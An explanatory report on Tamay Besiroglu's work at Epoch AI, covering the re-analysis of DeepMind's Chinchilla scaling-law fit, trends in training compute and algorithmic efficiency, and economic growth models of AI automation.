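# Tamay Besiroglu's research at Epoch AI on compute, algorithms, scaling laws and economic growth

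## Besiroglu's role at Epoch AI and the re-analysis of the Chinchilla scaling law

Tamay Besiroglu studies how fast artificial intelligence is improving and how that could affect the economy. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on machine-learning systems and uses the trends to forecast where the field is going. He was its associate director until 2025, when he left to start a company.

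Besiroglu wrote nearly all of his published work with co-authors. It includes a 2022 study of the growth of training compute, a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive economic growth, two papers from 2024 on algorithmic progress in language models and on the Chinchilla scaling law, and a 2025 economic model of AI automation.

The Chinchilla re-analysis is the easiest of Besiroglu's papers to check, because its code is public and it covers only whether another laboratory fit its curve correctly. The answer also matters for his other work, which uses the same scaling law to measure algorithmic progress.

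### The law and the three ways of estimating it

A language model is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. The number of parameters is written N. The training text is divided into tokens, each a word or part of one, and D is the number of tokens. The loss (L) measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Training compute (C) is the total arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

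Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP, and the backward pass that works out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4. On a fixed compute budget, a bigger model therefore has to train on less text. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D, and laboratories use one to estimate that split from small runs before they pay for a large one.

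In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

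The law in their paper has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since even that couldn't guess the next word of a text every time. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the training text grow. With α near 0.35, doubling the parameters reduces A/N^α by about a fifth.

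The compute-optimal split follows by algebra. Along a fixed budget, the best point is where one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

best N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)),

and the best D is whatever the budget leaves. At a = 0.5 parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale. Below 0.5, the recommended number of tokens per parameter climbs as budgets grow.

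Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, which later papers call Approaches 1, 2 and 3. For the training-curve method, they trained models of set sizes for four different lengths each and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to those best runs gave a = 0.50. For the fixed-budget method, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then fitted a parabola to loss against model size at each budget to find the size with the lowest loss, which gave a = 0.49. For the formula method, they fitted all five numbers in the law to the final losses at once and calculated a from the exponents, which gave 0.46.

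The effect of a 0.04 gap in an exponent grows with model size. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the training-curve and fixed-budget methods put the optimal amount of training data at 205 billion and 220 billion tokens, while the formula method puts it at 410 billion. For a trillion-parameter model, the first two methods give 21 trillion and 27 trillion, and the formula method gives 94 trillion. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is consistent with the first two methods but not with the formula method.

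Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to their data. They argued that the curve of optimal model size against compute bent slightly downwards at high compute, and that their fitting procedure gave more weight to the high-compute runs, so the formula yielded smaller optimal models. Other researchers had meanwhile used the five fitted numbers in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of how to divide compute between training a model and running it.

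### Rebuilding the data from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You set out to redo the formula method. They did not have DeepMind's table of results, so they used a scatter plot from DeepMind's paper with one point per model. They converted the PDF into a vector format, which records each point's exact coordinates and colour. The coordinates gave the model size and training compute, from which they calculated the number of tokens using C ≈ 6ND. The colour gave the loss, according to the scale printed beside the plot.

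This yielded 245 points, of which they excluded five. They fitted the remaining 240 using the same formula, starting values for the search and measure of error as the original, which was the Huber loss on the logarithm of the loss. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of a few unusual runs on the fitted curve.

Besiroglu and his colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their fit with a bootstrap. They drew 240 points at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the law, repeating this 4,000 times. The standard errors in the table come from the spread of the 4,000 results. The original values come from comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which give more decimal places than the printed text.

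| | New fit (standard error) | Original fit, unrounded |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 (124.58) | 406.4 |
| α | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.3392 |
| B | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 410.7 |
| β | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.2849 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.456 |

The two estimates of B look furthest apart, but the difference is not statistically significant, because a larger B combined with a larger β gives almost the same curve over the range of the data. The significant differences are in E and β. For all five parameters together, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸ that a difference this large would arise by chance.

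### The interval that needed 600,000 training runs

The original paper also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, meant to cover the middle 80% of bootstrap results. This range is so narrow that it excludes the 0.456 implied by the paper's own unrounded exponents.

The new bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. The original interval is 0.001 wide, or fifty times narrower. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval that narrow would take 50², or 2,500, times as many training runs as the 240 in the re-analysis, which is 600,000. The paper's text prints the multiplication as 240 × 2116, which comes to about 508,000; 2116 is 46², probably left over from the interval width before rounding. DeepMind had between 400 and 500 runs, far fewer than either total, so no correct procedure could have produced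 the original interval from the data.

### Two causes

The first version of the replication, from April 2024, showed that something was wrong but did not identify what. The revised version, from May 2024, gives two causes.

One cause of the misfit is rounding. The printed paper gives β as 0.28, while the source file has 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, dropping the 0.0049 inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 10¹¹ tokens. Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit. On a log-likelihood scale, where higher means a better fit, the printed parameters score 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the new fit 880.

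The remaining 42 points come from the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting values. DeepMind's code averaged the Huber losses over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average and the sum have the same minimum, but an optimiser stops once its measured progress falls below a set threshold, and dividing by several hundred runs makes that measure several hundred times smaller. The search therefore stopped before reaching the minimum. During the original bootstrap the parameters hardly moved from their starting values, which explains why the repeated fits agreed so closely. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the original paper, confirmed this account on Twitter after the first version of their paper came out.

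So the three methods had disagreed because of a software setting, and the 2022 explanation, which relied on the shape of the data, was unnecessary. Outsiders can rarely catch this kind of error. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described their curve-fitting method and 19 shared analysis code.

### What the two fits recommend at Chinchilla's budget

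Chinchilla's training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Putting both sets of parameters into the formula for the best N gives:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Chinchilla as built | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

These are hand calculations from the published parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues give rounder ratios of about 20 for their fit and about 70 for the original.

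At Chinchilla's actual size, the two fits differ mainly in the loss due to limited data. In the new fit, limited model size adds 0.081 to the loss and limited data adds 0.075. These are nearly equal, so moving compute from one to the other would gain little. In the original fit, the figures are 0.085 and 0.142, which implies that Chinchilla was trained on far too little text and that DeepMind should have built a model little more than half the size. The same calculation with the rounded exponents printed in the original paper gives 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter.

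The new fit is very imprecise at larger scales. For compute budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How far to trust data read off a plot

The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss value to about 0.01. The axis for model size has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and his co-authors had to assume that the middle of each printed label lines up with its value. The 245 points are also only part of a set of more than 400, and if the missing runs differ systematically from the visible ones, a correct fit to the full set could be different. These limitations make the new parameter values less certain, but they do not threaten the main finding, because Borgeaud's confirmation of the early stopping does not depend on the digitised data.

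The five outliers matter more. They are near 10¹⁹ FLOP, where some of the larger models had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. All five were trained on extremely little text for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and nobody has explained why they did so badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the main fit. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with the outliers included and report that their conclusions hold, with a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter.

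The appendix table does not quite support that. It lists α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, which imply a = 0.567, but the value printed beneath them is 0.512. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the listed parameters give about 6 tokens per parameter. This fit is too uncertain for 6 to be a serious rival estimate (B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650). Still, the close match between the new fit and Chinchilla's 20 to 1 depends partly on dropping five outliers. Even with the outliers included, the new parameters fit the data better than the unrounded original ones by 43 points of log-likelihood, so the case that the original fit was wrong does not depend on dropping them.

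### Later work on fitting scaling laws

The advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well on DeepMind's models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper differ from those implied by its listed model designs by up to 15.2%. They ran the replication's code with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the best ratio but kept it the same across compute budgets, while adding a constant to every count made the ratio vary with the budget. The second distortion is realistic, since some studies count the parameters that encode the vocabulary and others leave them out. Because the work reuses existing training runs, it tests how sensitive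 the fit is but adds no new evidence about how models behave.

The replication had treated agreement with the training-curve and fixed-budget methods as a sign that its own fit was right. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, weaken that argument by showing that the fixed-budget method is biased even on noise-free artificial data. The loss curve is not a true parabola. When α and β differ, one side is steeper than the other, so the minimum of the fitted parabola is slightly off the real one. If the range of model sizes is centred equally well at every budget, the error is the same each time and *a* comes out correct, though the recommended sizes are off by a constant factor. If the centring drifts from one budget to the next, *a* is wrong too.

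For the published Chinchilla law, the error from curve shape alone is small, at most about 5% in the recommended tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP. Errors in real experiments are larger. Czech and colleagues used the replication's technique to recover the test runs for Meta's Llama 3 from a figure. They estimated that the fixed-budget method had overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%, wasting 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's own budget, they estimated the waste at 37.9%, or 12.5% after filtering out badly placed points. All these estimates use the formula method as the benchmark, which they consider better when the optimiser runs properly. Their own formula fits to 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, gave values of a between 0.557 and 0.567, well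 above the replication's 0.513 and close to what its exponents imply with the outliers left in.

Even when the optimiser fully converges, forecasts from the fitted law can remain uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs, one of them the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the law in the standard way. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec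 and Frei held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so their result applies to forecasts of future models' performance and not to the ratio itself.

The formula may also be wrong. The Chinchilla law adds the two shortfalls, which assumes that the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two newer grids of training runs and found that increasing model size and text together lowers the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two shortfalls to a power k before adding E, so k = 1 gives the Chinchilla law. On the newer grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and prediction errors typically fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and there was almost no gain. The new formula was slightly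 better at predicting runs with more text (an average error of 0.51% against 0.63%) and slightly worse for larger models (1.28% against 1.16%).

For DeepMind's own runs, the law that Besiroglu and his co-authors refitted remains about as good as the newer alternative. On other datasets, the choice of formula can greatly change the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. On one of the newer grids, extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla law gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the alternative gives between 20 and 40. On the other grid, the alternative's recommended ratio rises with compute instead of falling. Videau and colleagues suspect that part of the difference between datasets comes from how each laboratory set its learning rates and batch sizes.

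## Trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The Chinchilla law describes models built in much the same way at about the same time. Besiroglu and his co-authors have also estimated how much more compute developers put into training over the years, and how much less they needed for the same result. The evidence for these estimates is weaker because it comes from models published by many groups, which often did not report how much compute they had used.

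### Growth in training compute

In early 2022, before Epoch AI was announced, Besiroglu and five co-authors collected data on 123 milestone machine-learning systems going back to 1952 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). They chose systems that had advanced the state of the art and were notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. If a system's paper did not give the training compute, they estimated it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the training time. They expect most of these estimates to be right within a factor of two.

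They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The slope of each line gives a doubling time.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The rate before 2010 is close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010 compute grew much faster than chips improved, so developers must also have been spending more.

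The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and includes OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues picked the group's members by eye and afterwards found a statistical cut-off that selected the same systems. Two looser cut-offs changed the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the rate does not depend much on the choice of cut-off. They were less sure that the large systems form a separate group.

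In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, based on 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Sevilla and colleagues get 3.7 months from 31 systems over nearly the same period, so the two datasets agree. One possible reason for the slower long-run figure is that growth slowed after 2017. Another is that Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line through two groups of systems, and a few systems that used very large amounts of compute late in the period made it steeper. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because a single fast trend fails to predict the compute used by later systems. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

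In their own figures, such fits depend heavily on the choice of dates. With all systems included, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall rate is slower because the first fitted line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts lower, near 5 × 10¹⁹. A doubling time estimated from only four or five years of data is therefore a poor guide to the long-run rate.

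Training compute has continued to grow at about its long-run rate. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months, and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at four- to sixfold. The large-scale group's ten-month doubling time would have meant only 2.3-fold growth a year, but Sevilla and colleagues had warned that this apparent slowdown might be noise.

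### Separating algorithms from compute in image recognition

Models also improved because researchers found better ways to train them. In this work, algorithmic progress means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute later models need to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found that the compute needed to match it had halved every 16 months. But the rate depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, and 0.67 months for 88%. Early designs might not reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost all the improvement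 at that level looks algorithmic.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to all the models in their dataset. Like the Chinchilla law, it has one term for limited data, but the other term uses compute in place of the number of parameters. They added a time trend to both. The compute term depends on

a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

where a₁ is the benefit of one year of better algorithms and a₂ × ln 2 is the benefit of doubling compute. Algorithms therefore take ln 2 × a₂/a₁ years to give the same benefit as one doubling. The fitted values are a₁ = 0.159 and a₂ = 0.154, which gives about eight months. Averaged over bootstrap refits, the figure is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. The time trend in the data term was too small to distinguish from zero.

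The formula can also divide an improvement between algorithms, compute and data, but the factors interact, so the split depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose an old model scores 50%, more compute alone would raise it to 60%, better algorithms alone would raise it to 65%, and both together would raise it to 80%. If compute is added first, it accounts for 10 points and algorithms for 20. If algorithms are added first, each accounts for 15. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders, of which there are six with three factors. In this two-factor example, it is 12.5 points for compute and 17.5 for algorithms.

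Using this method, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed between 25% and 70% of the gain in accuracy to algorithms, depending on which two models they compared. The share was highest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, two models trained on the same amount of data. It was lowest between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, where compute accounted for half the gain and data for a quarter.

### The same method for language models

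In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results on three standard text datasets for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Only 231 of the models had all the information they needed. They also kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the fit, which removed about 50 more.

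They then replaced the parameters N and training tokens D in the Chinchilla law with effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. If parameter efficiency has doubled since the reference year, a model with one billion parameters counts as one with two billion. Ho and colleagues fitted the law's constants to their own data, so DeepMind's error in fitting the Chinchilla law does not affect these estimates.

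Parameter efficiency doubles every T_N = ln 2/g_N years, and data efficiency every T_D = ln 2/g_D years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the combined doubling time T_C follows from

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the combined doubling time would be eight months. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the reference year. In this example, algorithms alone would double it every eight months, and the physical compute needed to reach a fixed loss would halve in the same time.

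Ho and colleagues tested how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Its coefficients imply that parameter efficiency doubled about every 12 years and data efficiency about every nine months, but neither trend is statistically significant. In the bootstrap refits, a higher value for one tended to come with a lower value for the other, so the data constrain their combined effect much better than the split between them.

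In a Shapley value analysis, larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models, and algorithms accounted for 5% to 40%. For the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older type of model that reads text one token at a time, to GPT-3, the shares were 81% and 19%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most later language models use. By their estimate, switching to it had the same effect as using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the pace they estimated.

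### Where the 22,000-fold gain comes from

The paper's most widely repeated figure is that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The preferred halving time of 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold increase, because nine years contain 12.9 halving periods and 2^12.9 is about 7,400.

Ho and colleagues based the extrapolation on an average over several variants of the formula. In the first version of the paper, the ten best variants together gave a median of 7.8 months, which would mean a nine-year gain of about 15,000-fold. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, the average was 7.5 months, which gives a 21,600-fold gain. That version also changed the preferred estimate to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months, which would mean a gain of over 200,000-fold.

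Even the order of magnitude of the 22,000 figure is uncertain, because small differences in the halving time produce very large differences in the total gain over nine years. The original 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains from about 17 million-fold down to 190-fold.

The paper multiplies the 22,000 by a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. The million is also rounded up, since doubling every six months for nine years gives about 260,000. With either figure, physical compute accounts for a little over half of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

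### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues themselves doubted this. They did not observe a 22,000-fold saving anywhere in their data, and they noted that recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers when both are small. They calculated that switching from the older scaling advice to Chinchilla's cut compute by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

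In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models. Neil Thompson of MIT co-authored both papers. The team started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes had little effect. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

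The savings also overlapped. The separate results for four components, multiplied together, predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four at once, the gain was only 1.33-fold. At this scale, about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes they tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to 76-fold.

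They next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Loss fell faster with compute for transformers, so switching to them saved more compute as models got larger. They extrapolated both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical frontier compute in 2023. At that scale, switching to the transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens by another 3.7, and the remaining changes by 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute. The abstract gives a total of 6,930, but these components match the 3,360 in the main text.

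Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap to the 2024 estimate at a factor of 6.5, but the two estimates cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' gain covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers 2014 to 2023. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues quote for Ho and colleagues' paper, 2.83-fold a year, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be closer to a factor of 28.

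If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured gain depended on growing compute budgets, and a developer who kept training small models would have gained far less from the same inventions. The 2024 paper's division of credit between algorithms and scale would then be harder to interpret, since much of what it counts as algorithmic progress would not have appeared without larger models.

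The measured rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because the models are always about twice as efficient as transformers.

### Newer estimates

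Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper with Besiroglu, responded in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives his own views rather than the institute's. He found the evidence for scale dependence fairly persuasive. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. He concluded that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from.

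Ho's main doubt about the experiment is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues add that they may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, and better settings would shrink the transformer's advantage.

Ho also accepted Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 method treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the method can attribute the effects of compute to algorithms, or the reverse. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Whitfill also found a bug in the code that had little effect on the results. Using updated data, Ho now puts the paper's estimate at threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.

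Even so, Ho's best guess is that progress is now faster, at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason step by step, which the 2024 paper left out. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data. One example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the BERT language model with 3% of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so some apparent savings depend on someone else having already trained a larger model.

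This matters for the highest estimates, which measure how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that needed the least compute to reach each level of ability. It finds efficiency gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

The table converts the halving times to yearly gains.

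| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | the same | 3.9-fold | 2.1 to 12 (90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models at frontier scale, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | none given |
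| MIRI | catch-up by language models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | none given |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | recent models, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

For models up to 2023, the central estimates of algorithmic progress are between two- and fourfold a year. The higher numbers cover later models and more kinds of improvement, so they are not direct evidence that the older estimates were too low. Ho thinks it possible that progress has sped up in recent years, but laboratories publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure this reliably.

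These estimates all concern the compute needed to train a model. The price of using one has also fallen for other reasons, which can include cheaper chips, competition between sellers and more efficient ways of running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A separate 2025 paper by Gundlach and co-authors, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), tried to remove some of these effects. It looked only at openly available models, to limit the influence of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

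## Models of economic growth under AI automation

Besiroglu and his co-authors use growth theory to estimate how better AI could affect the economy. In these models, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and the stock of ideas. Investment can increase capital but not the number of workers, so the growth rate depends heavily on how much human work computers can take over.

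### Research that relies more on computers

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) considered a case in which AI changes only research. Using data on 151 deep-learning models for two computer-vision tasks, they estimated how strongly performance responded to more compute and to more skilled research teams. They calculated that an efficient laboratory would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing. In most American science and engineering fields, equipment accounts for less than 20% of the research budget.

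The number of scientists grows about as fast as the population, but a growing economy can keep buying more computers. In a model by Besiroglu and his coauthors, a shift towards computing therefore raises the growth rate permanently. If all American research became as dependent on computing as computer vision research is, productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, or 1.7 to 2 times the 1948–2021 average of 1.2%.

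This estimate generalises from two tasks with plenty of labelled data, where extra compute probably helps more than it would in fields with expensive measurements. The implied growth also depends on the task, at 1.6% to 1.8% for image classification alone and 3.1% to 3.9% for object detection alone.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. They counted growth as explosive if, in even one year, world output was at least 30% above its previous annual peak. Comparing output with the peak excludes recoveries from a crash.

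In their introduction, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In their conclusion, they give similar odds, but conditional on the arrival of AI that can do nearly all work. They defend the conditional claim, which is the weaker of the two. On their scale, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

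**More workers and more ideas.** If AI can replace workers, labour becomes another kind of capital, and output is

Y = A × K^β

K is everything that investment can multiply, including AI workers. A is productivity, or how much output a given K yields. At β = 1, doubling K doubles output. Productivity grows through research, but ideas get harder to find as it rises:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ/A^φ

where I is spending on research, λ sets how much extra spending helps and φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

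Suppose output, K and research spending (I) all grow at the same steady rate g. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, A^φ must grow as fast as I^λ, so A grows at (λ/φ)g. K adds βg to output growth, so output grows at (λ/φ + β)g. If λ/φ + β equals 1, growth can continue at g forever. If it is more than 1, output grows faster than the investment behind it, the extra output pays for more investment, and growth accelerates.

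Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ ≈ 0.32 from a 2020 study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by about 25%, and growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. Building a copy of every factory and staffing it with AI workers should roughly double output, which would put β near 1. Today investment increases only capital, whose exponent is about 0.3, so β is about 0.3 and growth does not accelerate.

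The condition does not say when growth would reach 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration could stop before then.

**Growth without new technology.** AI workers might multiply fast enough even if productivity never rose again. In this model, output is A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L now counts both human and AI workers. Society saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers, at a cost of c dollars each, and on ordinary capital. Growth is fastest when AI workers get 70% of the investment. Erdil and Besiroglu set A to match the US economy of 2019 and get a long-run growth rate of

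g = 1262 × s/c^0.7

Setting g to at least 0.3 and solving for c gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, they assume that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, and that a dollar of hardware supplies 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. An AI worker then costs $15,000, a tenth of $150,000, so s^(10/7) must be at least 0.1 and s at least 0.2, a normal saving rate for a Western country. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and society would have to save its entire output.

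Some of the other assumptions are generous. The formula omits depreciation, even though the hardware estimate assumes that chips last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that depreciation of 30% a year would double the required saving rate to 0.4, which some East Asian countries have reached. They also leave out the cost of robots, although an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

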